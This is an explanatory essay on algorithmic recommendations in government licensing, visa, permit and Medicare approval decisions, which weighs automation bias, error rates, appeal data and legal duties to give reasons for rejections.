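# Human accountability when an algorithm recommends a rejection: augmentation and automation in regulatory decisions

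## What does it mean for an algorithm to recommend a rejection?

Governments make many decisions in response to applications. A person who wants to open a pharmacy, build a house, sell a medicine, enter a country, draw a benefit or receive a research grant sends documents to a public authority, where an official compares them with a legal standard and may reject the application. Here, "rejection" means any decision that denies, cancels or withdraws a licence, approval, permit, visa, benefit or grant. "Refusal" and "denial" are other legal terms for it.

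Authorities now use software at almost every stage of regulatory decision-making. Some programs only check that a form is complete. Others produce a recommended rejection, which is an output that proposes a rejection or marks a case as failing before any official has decided. How much that output matters depends on the type of software, when the output enters the file, and what the official does with it.

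### Rules, scores and text

A fixed rule produces a yes or a no. Someone writes a legal requirement as a condition (a pharmacy must name a registered pharmacist) and the computer tests the file against it. If the file fails, anyone can trace the failure to that condition. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s, which worked from answers that specialists had formulated in advance. Their strict rules did not fit well with a world in which many things are a matter of degree, and gathering the specialists' knowledge took a great deal of time and money.

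Developers build a statistical model by having a program find which features went with which outcomes in past cases. Given a new application, the model returns a number, such as the estimated probability that this licensee will break the rules. This is attractive because nobody has to write the criteria down, but the model also carries over whatever habits shaped the old cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how a British medical school in the 1980s used its earlier admission files to build a program for sorting applicants. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

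A language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Copilot, produces text, such as a summary of the file, an answer to a question or a draft letter. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *AI in Regulation*, warns regulators that such text can sound confident and be factually wrong. Someone who sees a score of 0.34 may at least ask how high is too high, a question that a well-written paragraph does not raise.

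Many products combine these techniques. One is CivCheck, which several North American cities use or have tried for building permits. According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, AI first reads the drawings and forms and turns them into structured data, which fixed rules then test. In such a design, a correct rule can still produce a wrong result if the AI misreads a drawing or form.

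### One application, from intake to appeal

In an invented case, a pharmacist named Ruth Keller applies for a licence to run a small pharmacy in a country town. Until last year she managed another pharmacy, whose owner retired and gave up its licence. Her application records this only as "licence surrendered".

At intake, software reads her documents and fills in an electronic form. It enters the surrendered licence under "previous licence withdrawn", so the file contains a mistake that counts against her before any official has opened it.

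The portal then checks whether the application is complete. A fixed rule requires anyone with a withdrawn licence to attach a statement about it, so the portal tells Keller that a document is missing. If the message shows her which field triggered the requirement, she can correct the field, which solves the problem. If it reads only "additional document required", she uploads a letter about the owner's retirement. The check passes because the rule tests only whether a document is present, not what it contains, and the false entry stays. If the portal had refused to accept the file, her application would have ended without a decision she could appeal.

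The software then triages applications, sorting them into streams that receive different speed or scrutiny. Canada's immigration department sorts visa applications this way, and the City of Bellevue (2026), in Washington State, is introducing AI-supported triage for permits. Keller's file goes into the slow stream, and she pays rent on empty premises while she waits. The reviewers in that stream see mostly files with problems and may come to expect problems.

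A statistical model now estimates that Keller has a 34% chance of a serious breach within two years. Without the false entry, the estimate would have been 9%. The authority's managers set the rejection threshold at 30% long before she applied, and nobody reconsiders it in her case. Because her score is above the threshold, the software issues a one-word recommendation, "reject". It would give the same recommendation to an applicant at 31% or 95%. The recommendation also leaves out that, if the model is right, about two in three applicants with Keller's score would run their pharmacies without a serious breach.

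A language model drafts the reasons, meaning the facts found, the rule applied and the link between them that justify a decision. In the draft, the applicant does not qualify because the regulations require a record of good conduct and the applicant's previous licence was withdrawn. This reads like the work of a competent official, but it does not describe how the system arrived at 34%, a figure that may rest on dozens of features. A model explanation would describe what led the system to that output, and it need not justify the decision in law. Officials already use drafting tools. Bellevue's staff edit and finalise machine-written answers, with citations, to questions that people ask before they apply, and the US Food and Drug Administration gives its staff an assistant called Elsa that summarises and drafts.

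A reviewer now opens the file for the first time. The reviewer is the official who considers a recommendation before the authority issues its decision. The screen shows the stream, the score, the word "reject" and a finished letter. Keller's own letter is attachment 14. A reviewer who reads it can override (depart from) the recommendation. The responsible official is the identified person who has legal authority for the decision and must answer for it. This may be the same reviewer, or a superior who signs forty letters in one afternoon.

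Keller then learns the outcome from the notice. She will spot the error at once if the notice cites the withdrawn licence, but she will have nothing to rebut if it refers only to "an overall assessment of risk". An appeal can correct the record if she files it in time and knows what to contest. If she gives up, the authority's records will show an unchallenged rejection, which developers may use to train the next version of the model as an example of a bad applicant.

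In this story, one misread phrase passed through six steps, and at each step the software did roughly what its designers intended. The reviewer then has to decide whether to disagree with a case that looks complete.

### From augmentation to automation

Augmentation means using a system to inform the official who makes the decision, while automation means letting a system's output take effect without an official judging the case. The pharmacy authority has many options between the two. It could give reviewers only a search tool, or it could show them missing documents, a score, or a recommendation with a draft letter attached. It could also send the draft automatically after five days unless a reviewer stops it. Any letter that no reviewer opened would then be an automated rejection, even if the manual called it something else.

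A tool can also move along this range while its official description stays the same. The Ministry for Regulation warns that decisions can drift toward automation without anyone choosing it. In Keller's authority, the drift might begin when reviewers start from the draft instead of writing their own reasons. Later, as the caseload grows, managers might ask reviewers to justify in writing each time they override the tool, but not each time they agree with it. Officially, a person would still make every decision. Zuiderveen Borgesius regards many of the risks of discrimination as similar for fully and partly automated decisions. He cites earlier work suggesting that people "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skill to judge the individual case, and because following the advice may reduce their own responsibility. The tendency to follow a system's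 output without checking it adequately is known as automation bias.

An advisory tool becomes decisive when reviewers rarely override it. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 rejections in a year and reviewers override ten. Without the reviewers, the other 990 applicants would still have been rejected, so the recommendation settled their cases.

Reviewers who agree with 99% of an algorithm's recommended rejections may still be doing their job well. Suppose they override ten of 1,000 recommendations. If only those ten were wrong, the reviewers caught every mistake. If 100 were wrong, including those ten, the other 90 people received a mistaken rejection with an official's name under it. Authorities can easily count overrides but often have little idea how many recommendations were wrong, so a high rate of agreement alone is very weak evidence of how well reviewers catch mistakes.

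### Ten applications

An incorrect decision on an application is either a wrong rejection, where the case met the legal standard, or a wrong approval, where it did not. Suppose Keller is one of ten applicants, seven of whom meet the standard.

| | Authority approves | Authority rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the legal standard (7)** | 5 correct approvals | 2 wrong rejections |
| **Does not meet it (3)** | 1 wrong approval | 2 correct rejections |

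The authority decided seven of the ten cases correctly, an accuracy of 70%, but two of its four rejections were wrong. If it had approved all ten applicants, it would also have got seven right, and would have licensed three unfit pharmacies. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether an error is a wrong approval, which endangers patients, or a wrong rejection, which deprives Keller of her business and the town of its pharmacy.

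With a score, managers can trade one error for the other by moving the cutoff. If they raise it from 30% to 40%, Keller gets her licence, but perhaps so does someone who should not have one. Managers will also tend to learn more about wrong approvals than wrong rejections, because a bad pharmacy that opens generates complaints and inspections, while a good one that never opened generates no data, so the mistake goes unnoticed unless the applicant appeals.

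### Denver's permit checker

Denver is a current example near the cautious end of the range. Its city council voted ten to one to approve a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver approves $4.6 million AI-powered permit review contract*. The dissenter, Flor Alvidrez, doubted that AI could reliably interpret complex rules. The city has since opened the tool as StartSmart for formal site development plans and building permits, according to ColoradoBiz's *Denver launches AI tool to speed permit application review*.

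An applicant uploads the plans, and the software fills in data fields and flags whatever is missing or faulty. The applicant can correct the plans or override the software's entries before submitting. City staff then receive the application with an AI-generated report on it, according to Route Fifty's *Denver launches AI platform to boost permitting efficiency and housing development* (2026). Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026) reports that Robert Peek, the permitting official in charge, compared the tool to "a smart checklist" and told councillors that staff would still do the final review.

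The order of events matters here because the flag reaches the applicant first, while she can still act on it, and a fault normally leads to a correction rather than a rejection. Keller would have been better off with such a tool, since she could have seen the false entry and changed it. Denver is also trying to solve a real problem. The city receives close to 1,000 applications a month and accepts about 37% of them on first submission, a share Peek wants to raise to 80%.

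Even so, reviewers receive the report with the file, and there are fewer people to check for anything it leaves out. Colorado Politics found that the city's planning department had cut its budgeted positions from 310 to 251. In Seattle, which tested CivCheck during 2025, permit staff worried that reviewers might look only at the items on the software's list.

Seattle's trial is the better guide to accuracy because the city published its counts. For the completeness check, CivCheck's employees ran the software on 29 old applications in which city staff had recorded 90 faults. The trial's checks covered 55 of those faults. The software caught 48, which is 87% of the faults covered and just over half of all those staff had found. It also flagged four applications for lacking a land survey that staff had deliberately waived. One site had steep slopes, which normally call for a survey, but all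 the work was inside an existing basement. The official knew that a survey would serve no purpose there, so it would have been wrong to reject the application because the software flagged it.

For the full review of building plans, the software's pass or fail matched the reviewer's final decision in 91.7% of checks. In 6.4% it passed an item that the reviewer sent back, and in 1.9% it failed an item that the reviewer accepted. Assuming the reviewers were right, as the comparison does, the software wrongly approved items more often than it wrongly rejected them. Peek had told Denver's councillors of "99% alignment with reviewer expectations" in other cities. The City of Seattle also counted a check as agreement when the reviewer left no comment, which happened on 93% of checks and may mean that the reviewers agreed or that they were busy. Still, they had done their own review before they saw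 the software's answer, a safeguard that disappears when the software's report arrives with the application.

Denver plans to track the number of review rounds and the share of projects that staff accept the first time. Both figures would improve if applicants submitted better plans, but also if reviewers, reassured by a clean report, let more faulty plans through.

### Two claims

People who want a human being between the software and the rejection usually make two claims. The first is that an authority owes the applicant a human decision, so a person must decide to reject her and justify doing so, neither of which the system's output can do. The second is that human review improves decisions, because reviewers catch more of the software's errors than they add of their own. Keller might be entitled to a human decision even if human reviewers turned out to be worse than the software. Legal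 and moral argument can settle the first claim, but only counts of wrong rejections and wrong approvals, with and without the reviewer, can settle the second.

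## Should rejections need a human decision when approvals do not?

Some authorities let software approve an application or place it in a queue, but require a person to make any rejection. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies this rule to a proposed humanitarian aid distribution system that ranks households for review but "never rejects anyone".

The rule allows authorities to automate approvals and bans them from automating rejections, but an authority could adopt either part without the other. The ban needs an argument that applies specifically to rejections. People usually cite the state's power over the applicant, the difficulty of correcting a mistake, or the fact that some applicants give up without objecting.

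### Power, cost and silence

An approval gives Ruth Keller the pharmacy licence she asked for, but a rejection uses the state's power to stop her from running a business, and the state owes her a justification. In The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger argues that before a state takes someone's liberty or property, it owes that person a reason, a chance to respond and a human being who has to listen. He cites *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the US Supreme Court required notice and a hearing before a state cuts off welfare payments. The people in that case were already receiving the benefit, so it most directly supports requiring a human decision when an authority cancels something. Keller's claim is weaker because she is asking for a new licence, and a researcher competing for a grant has an even weaker one. Approvals can also use public power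 against someone, such as a neighbour who will lose daylight to a newly permitted block of flats.

One argument for requiring a human decision only for rejections is that the applicant has to get a wrong rejection corrected. An authority that wrongly approves an application can usually inspect, investigate and revoke the approval, and has paid staff to do so, but a wrongly rejected applicant has to work out what happened, find the documents and wait. Steiger gives the example of Omega Young, a cancer patient. Indiana's automated benefits system cut her off for missing an appointment while she was in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

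Much smaller burdens can also decide a case. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for injections in his spine. After Medicare introduced a new approval process, the clinic asked him to make an extra trip to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. The argument from these burdens loses its force where a mistake is easy to correct, though, as it would have been if the portal had shown Keller the false entry.

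The last argument is that wrongly rejected people may never come back, so the error stays hidden. Suppose software rejects 10,000 people, 50 appeal, and 40 of them win. The authority knows of 40 wrong rejections but can't tell whether the other 9,950 cases include ten more or a thousand, so it can keep using a bad system for years. An official who wrongly rejects someone gets no feedback either, so this argument supports rechecking a random sample of rejections at least as strongly as it supports having a person make each one. Having a person decide does add a chance to catch the error before the applicant is rejected.

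### Canada's visa tools

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used automation to assess more than seven million applications. According to IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, its tools "do not refuse or recommend refusing any applications". This rules out both automated rejections and recommended rejections that an officer would then confirm. The department told Parliament much the same in 2024 (openparliament.ca).

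IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains how this works for a visitor record, a document that can extend a visitor's stay. A tool separates routine applications from complex ones. It approves the eligibility of the routine ones and sends the rest to an officer without a recommendation. An officer runs security and criminal checks on every applicant, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. Officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and a machine-learning program derived others from past files. Staff review all the rules before use.

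In this design, a wrong automatic approval still reaches an officer before it does harm. But for some types of application, the department automates the whole approval, including admissibility and the final decision, using rules that officers wrote. The Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice* describes the same asymmetry and traces the legal authority for electronic systems to Part 4.1 of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act.

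The department's public statements are sometimes less precise than its own documents. The minister's press secretary told reporters that AI "plays no role in decision-making on immigration applications", according to Global News (2026). But IRCC describes tools that make approval decisions, some using rules derived from machine learning. The statement is accurate only if approving somebody's eligibility isn't a decision, or if a rule stops being AI once a person has checked it. The department could more simply claim only that no tool rejects anyone.

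Immigration lawyers doubt that officers really decide every rejection. Jacqueline Bonisteel told The Canadian Press that rejections used to show that an officer had engaged with the evidence, but now mostly contain stock lines. Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a case in which the reasons for a rejection had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The Toronto Star reported a rejection that included invented job duties after a review that used generative AI, which IRCC does not permit officers to use when deciding applications. These accounts come from people who see the failures, so they cannot show how common the failures are.

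Court figures do not settle the question either. Global News reports that the Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020 and more than 28,000 in 2025. Some lawyers partly blame automation for the increase. The department points to record numbers of decisions and more applications than places, which would also produce more lawsuits.

### The files left in the queue

Fast approval for some applicants affects the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a visa and 900 of them meet the legal standard. A tool approves 600 as routine, including five who do not meet it. Of the 400 left for officers, 305 qualify and 95 do not, so the share of unqualified applicants has risen from one in ten to nearly one in four. An officer who knows this has some reason to be more suspicious of every remaining file. She may treat the missing approval as a weak recommendation to reject, even though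 the tool has made no recommendation against any of these applicants and most of them qualify.

IRCC acknowledges that officers will approve most of the visitor-record cases that its tool does not approve. Its strategy still lists triage among low-risk administrative tasks that are "not part of the decision-making process". That label is harder to reconcile with the 2024 answer to Parliament, which describes systems that also flag potential risk factors for an officer to investigate.

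Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports interviews with lawyers who represent people in the slower stream. Yameena Ansari said that applicants cannot formally challenge how the software classified them, and that the records they can obtain have no simple note of whether it did. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed argued that a high-risk flag makes officers look for grounds to reject. She cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also said she had seen risk indicators mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. This may be because the flags rarely matter or because officers rarely write them down.

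A delay alone can deprive an applicant of what she applied for. Jagannathan describes a University of Toronto study that compared the department's assessment of its visa triage with thousands of Reddit posts. Applicants wrote of delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department had rated such effects as at most moderate and reversible. People who post about their visas are probably unhappier than those who don't, but even one missed wedding shows that some effects of delay can't be reversed.

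Sorting could instead help the people in the slow stream. If a tool takes 600 easy files off officers' desks, they can spend the saved hours on the remaining 400, which is the benefit IRCC claims. The department could measure and publish the time officers spent on complex files before and after it introduced each tool. If managers used the saved hours to cut staff or raise quotas, applicants in the slow stream would face the suspicion without getting the extra attention.

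A queue does more harm when there is too little aid for everyone in it. Suppose an aid agency can help 1,000 households and software ranks 3,000 of them. The last 2,000 will get nothing, even though nobody rejected them. A reviewer could move one of them up the list, but only if she reads beyond the first 1,000. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that ranked rural households from mobile-phone data and missed 53% of those it was trying to reach. The software was no worse than the government's options for selecting people by area, which would have missed between 55% and 67%. Still, a household ranked below the cutoff may never receive a decision it could contest.

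The same is true of research grants and visas with an annual cap. Each approval uses up a place that somebody else wanted. If software hands out most of the places automatically, requiring an official to sign the rejections achieves very little.

### Medicare's contractors

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people who are at least 65 or have a disability, has adopted the rule in a setting where financial incentives work against it. Traditional Medicare pays doctors' bills and seldom requires advance approval. In January 2026, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model changed that in six states. Doctors there must either request advance approval for 13 kinds of service, including spinal injections and nerve stimulators, or face a review before Medicare pays. Six private technology companies carry out the reviews.

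The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets different rules for approvals and rejections in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). A company may let software "affirm" a request, a preliminary finding that Medicare is likely to pay, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every "non-affirmation", or rejection. CMS makes a stronger promise on its website, quoted in Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), that licensed clinicians *determine* all recommendations for non-payment. A clinician who opens a file that software has already marked as failing, and agrees after ten seconds, has reviewed the rejection, but it is doubtful that she has determined it. Canada's ban on recommended rejections would prevent this situation, if officers can rely on the ban.

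One incident shows the rule working as its supporters intend. About a month before the launch, the company Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until it had developed the full version. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found the exchange in records that it sued to obtain (EFF, 2026). An unfinished system that rejected every request would have done far more harm to patients.

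CMS pays each company a percentage of what its rejections save. For a rejected request that never becomes a paid claim, CMS takes the average payment for that service in the region over the previous 12 months, subtracts an allowance for claims Medicare would have denied anyway, and pays the company its share of the remainder. Suppose the average payment is $2,000, Medicare used to deny 3% of such claims, and the company's share is 20%. A rejection that stands earns the company $388, and an approval earns it nothing.

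CMS anticipated the temptation and added safeguards. A company gets only one payment if it rejects the same request repeatedly within 120 days. If the doctor resubmits, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year, and it takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. It also audits decisions and lowers the pay of companies with poor quality scores. According to EFF, however, low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%, which would leave at least $349 of the $388. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

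Most of these safeguards depend on someone pursuing the request after it is rejected. If a wrongly rejected patient gives up, CMS has no resubmission or appeal to act on, and the error counts against the company only if an audit finds it. A doctor may resubmit a request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. But she can file a formal appeal only after she has treated the patient, billed Medicare and had the claim denied, so somebody must first risk bearing the cost of the treatment.

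Early results show that the programme changed behaviour, but not whether the change was for the better. Two of the companies rejected more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and one of them, Virtix, rejected more than it approved. The rejections could reflect bad decisions or bad requests. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other services by 19.5%. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said that they could not yet tell whether patients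 had gone without useless treatment or treatment they needed. CMS can calculate the savings to the dollar and pay out a share of them before anyone knows whether patients needed the treatment.

A ban on automated rejections does not keep the number of rejections low either. Cohere Health, the company responsible for Texas, says that it uses its technology only to automate approvals. Officials and the company estimated that about 62% of requests there succeeded on the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. People had to review the other 38%, which added delay.

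### California and Arizona

Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025) discusses the clinician requirement alongside recent state bans on fully automated medical decisions. Among the state laws on private health insurers, California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issue to decide medical necessity. It prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

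California's legislators included delay in their ban, which covers the slow queues that Canada's rule still allows. Arizona's legislators were more concerned about doctors who sign whatever the software recommends. California's ban will be easier for a regulator to enforce where software acted alone, because there will be no doctor's decision on file. Independent judgement is much harder to check, since a careful director who agrees with the software leaves almost the same record as a careless one.

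Both laws let insurers automate approvals. European data-protection law, by contrast, restricts wholly automated decisions with serious effects, whether they are approvals or rejections.

### When approval is the dangerous answer

An insurer mostly loses money when it wrongly approves a treatment, but a drug regulator that wrongly approves a medicine may injure people who had no part in the application. In the late 1950s a German company began to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. A system that approved routine-looking applications and sent only the doubtful ones to a person might well have approved it, because the danger did not stand out in the manufacturer's file.

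A wrong rejection can cause as many deaths as a wrong approval. If a regulator turns down a drug that would have prevented 500 deaths a year, those patients die of their disease, and their families have no reason to connect the deaths to the regulator. The manufacturer can appeal, but it may decide that a small market does not justify another trial. The argument from silence is stronger here than for visas, because most of the people a wrong rejection harms never applied for anything. Requiring a human decision may not help them much, because an official who approves a harmful drug can expect a public inquiry, while one who rejects a useful drug will probably hear nothing. This gives a cautious official a reason to reject.

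These cases weaken the argument for allowing automated approvals, but not the argument for banning automated rejections. Automating approvals makes sense where a wrong approval does little damage, someone will notice it in time, and the authority can reverse it. The visitor-record tool comes close to meeting these conditions, because an officer sees every file afterwards. Medicine approvals do not meet them, and neither do building permits, because a wrong permit is hard to reverse once the concrete has set. Wrong approvals were also the more common error in Seattle's trial of CivCheck. If the city let such a program approve plans and had officials check only the plans that failed, it would no longer be looking for wrong approvals.

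CMS notes that patients can be harmed both by unnecessary operations and by delays in necessary care. It cites an estimate that treatment by providers later charged with fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. To limit the harm from delay, it began with mostly elective services. EFF found a planning document in which CMS considers adding cancer treatment and air ambulances. A patient who needs either could die while waiting for the human decision that the rule guarantees.

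### Would a human appeal be enough?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision. He finds no general justification for one in accuracy, the chance to take part, the need for reasons, or the effects on others. He would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", roughly one from a system whose errors the authority has measured and kept within legal bounds. On this view, an authority might let software reject applications and have a person review only the rejections that applicants contest. That would be cheaper and would let officials concentrate on those cases.

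Whether this is enough depends on who appeals. Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, provides data on an unusually large number of cases. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) also gives figures for traditional Medicare before WISeR, though the latest comparable appeal figures are from 2022.

| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
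|---|---|---|
| **Requests that the insurer or CMS denied** | 4.1 million (7.7%) | 72,029 (27.6%) |
| **Share of denials that led to an appeal** | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| **Share of appeals that succeeded** | 80.7% | 28.7% |

In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials and won, fully or partly, in about 380,000 cases. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. The number of wrong denials must lie between about 380,000 (9% of the total), if all the unappealed denials were correct, and more than three million, if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. These figures are not enough to narrow that range, because the appealed cases are not a random sample. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or an urgent need.

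A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Success rates also vary widely between insurers, from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, and most appeals in traditional Medicare failed. The Medicare Advantage success rate is therefore a poor guide to appeals over visas or pharmacy licences. The low rate of appeal is a more reliable finding, since it appears in both parts of Medicare and at every large insurer. Even at CVS Health, where people appealed most often, four out of five denials went unchallenged.

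These figures count against relying on appeals alone, but they do not show that a human should make the first decision. They do not separate denials that involved AI from those that did not. Federal rules also require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it, and insurers still reversed hundreds of thousands of denials in 2024. Appeal rates do not show whether reviewers remove more errors than they add.

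An authority that accepts Huq's argument could make appeals easier by sending a notice that names the disputed fact and includes a button to contest it. Some people would still be too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal. To reach them, the authority would have to send every automated rejection to a human appeal without waiting for a request, and hold the rejection back until someone had decided. Every rejected applicant would then have received a human decision.

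## Can an algorithm's output be the reason for a rejection?

An official who reads Ruth Keller's file and agrees with the software still has to tell her why she can't have the licence. The software's output is a figure, 34%, and the word "reject". He could copy both into the notice, but whether they would amount to a reason depends on what reasons are for.

One purpose is to let the applicant correct the facts. Keller knows more about her old pharmacy than anyone at the authority, but she can't use that knowledge until she learns which fact counted against her. Reuben Steiger's article in The Contrarian gives an example from Texas. In 2022, Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter when he applied for food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for her. They qualified, but the state turned them down, and each time he called, nobody could explain why. Legal-aid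 lawyers later traced the problem to the state's automated eligibility system, which had wrongly denied thousands of people.

Reasons also give a court something to test. Judges who review a rejection don't usually decide the application afresh. They ask whether the official applied the right rule, had evidence for the facts, and considered what the law required. If the authority gives no reasons, judges have to either trust its decision or decide the application themselves.

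Finally, writing reasons can help even before anyone reads them, because the official has to connect the evidence to a rule. To write that a regulator withdrew Keller's licence, the official needs a date and a ground for the withdrawal. If he looks in the file, he will find neither, and may then notice that the withdrawal never happened.

### Three letters to Ruth Keller

Suppose the authority is choosing between three versions of the notice. The shortest gives her the score:

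> We have refused your application. We estimate the probability of a serious breach within two years at 34%, and we refuse applications above 30%.

Keller can hardly contest this reason. She could argue that the model is unreliable or the limit too strict, but she would need a statistician and the authority's data. She can't dispute the false entry because the letter doesn't mention it. Replying that she will run the pharmacy properly wouldn't rebut the authority's claim, which is only that about a third of applicants like her fail to do so.

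Another version adds a model explanation, in the form of a list of influential factors:

> The factors that raised your score most were a withdrawn licence, not having owned a pharmacy before, and premises far from a hospital. Without the withdrawn licence, your score would have been 9%.

This may be all she needs. She sees the mistake, sends proof that the owner retired, and the score drops to 9%. But if a regulator really had withdrawn the licence, she would know that this raised the score but not why it should count against her. She might also wonder whether the law lets the authority hold the distance to a hospital against her, when a remote town arguably needs a pharmacy more. The model uses that factor because it was correlated with breaches in past cases, which doesn't make it a lawful ground for rejection.

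The last version contains a reasoned finding:

> Regulation 8 requires a record of good conduct. Last year the regulator withdrew the licence of the pharmacy you managed. We treat a withdrawal as evidence of poor conduct by the manager unless she shows that she was not responsible. You have not shown this, so we refuse your application.

Keller can contest nearly every sentence. The owner gave up the licence, so the regulator did not withdraw it. Because the licence was his, even a withdrawal might have reflected his conduct rather than hers. Regulation 8 may not require her to prove her innocence. The authority overlooked attachment 14, her letter about the retirement. A court could consider any of these points.

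The reasoned letter is no more accurate than the others, since it contains the same false entry, and a language model could have written it, which raises other problems. But a reader can find the error in it and say why it matters. The letter also makes the score unnecessary. If the finding is correct and the authority has interpreted the rule correctly, the rejection would stand even with a score of 9%, while a score of 34% wouldn't make up for a wrong finding.

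### What the law requires

US federal agencies must promptly notify anyone whose written application they deny. Under 5 U.S.C. 555(e), in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, the notice must include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. One sentence may be enough. If an applicant left out a required signature, the agency only needs to point that out, but an algorithm's output of 34% is not self-explanatory. After a formal hearing, the Act's text on GovInfo requires the decision to include findings, conclusions and the reasons for them on every material issue.

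The US Supreme Court also limits which reasons an agency may rely on in court. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company exchange shares they had bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company. It based the refusal on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the refusal, and would not uphold it on grounds that the Commission had not used. If Keller's authority were a federal agency and gave her score as its only ground, its lawyers couldn't later defend the rejection by arguing that she also lacked experience. An applicant who wins such a case may still be rejected again on other grounds. After the 1943 ruling, the Commission reached the same result for better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

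In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The federal road safety agency had scrapped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it doubted that the belts would do much good. It had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The case was about a general rule, but courts also apply the test to individual decisions.

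Agencies can still use statistics. US courts let them rely on models of air pollution, for instance, if they can explain the assumptions and why the model fits the problem. Keller's score could therefore be evidence, but the authority would have to explain why the regulations make a predicted breach relevant to her application and why it set the limit at 30%.

Canada's leading case, *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), involved an official who adopted someone else's recommendation. Alexander Vavilov's parents were Russian spies living in Toronto under false names when he was born. The Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on a junior analyst's report that treated his parents as employees of a foreign government, whose children do not become citizens at birth. Canada's Supreme Court found the decision unreasonable because the report had not dealt with strong arguments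 that this exception covers only people with diplomatic immunity. The Court held that where the law requires reasons, the official must use them to justify the decision, and a justifiable outcome alone is not enough. The reasons must also respond more closely to the person's case when more is at stake for them. Judges don't expect perfection, though, and they accept short reasons from busy visa offices.

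Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them and the right to see their file, and it requires the administration to give reasons. It applies to the EU's own institutions and agencies. National authorities have similar duties under national law and the general principles of EU law.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, although courts often find that fairness requires them. *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, argues that a regulator that cannot explain an AI-assisted decision could face a claim of procedural unfairness. The firm has an interest in such lawsuits, but its prediction follows from ordinary public law.

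### A phone contract in Vienna

The EU's highest court has ruled on how much a person may learn about an automated score. In that case, a mobile operator refused a phone contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. When she asked how the agency had arrived at her score, it said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

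An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. He also wanted scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU instead held that EU data-protection law gives someone in CK's position a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or an account of every step would not be enough, because she couldn't follow it. The Vienna court could, however, accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which Keller's letter provides with its 9% figure.

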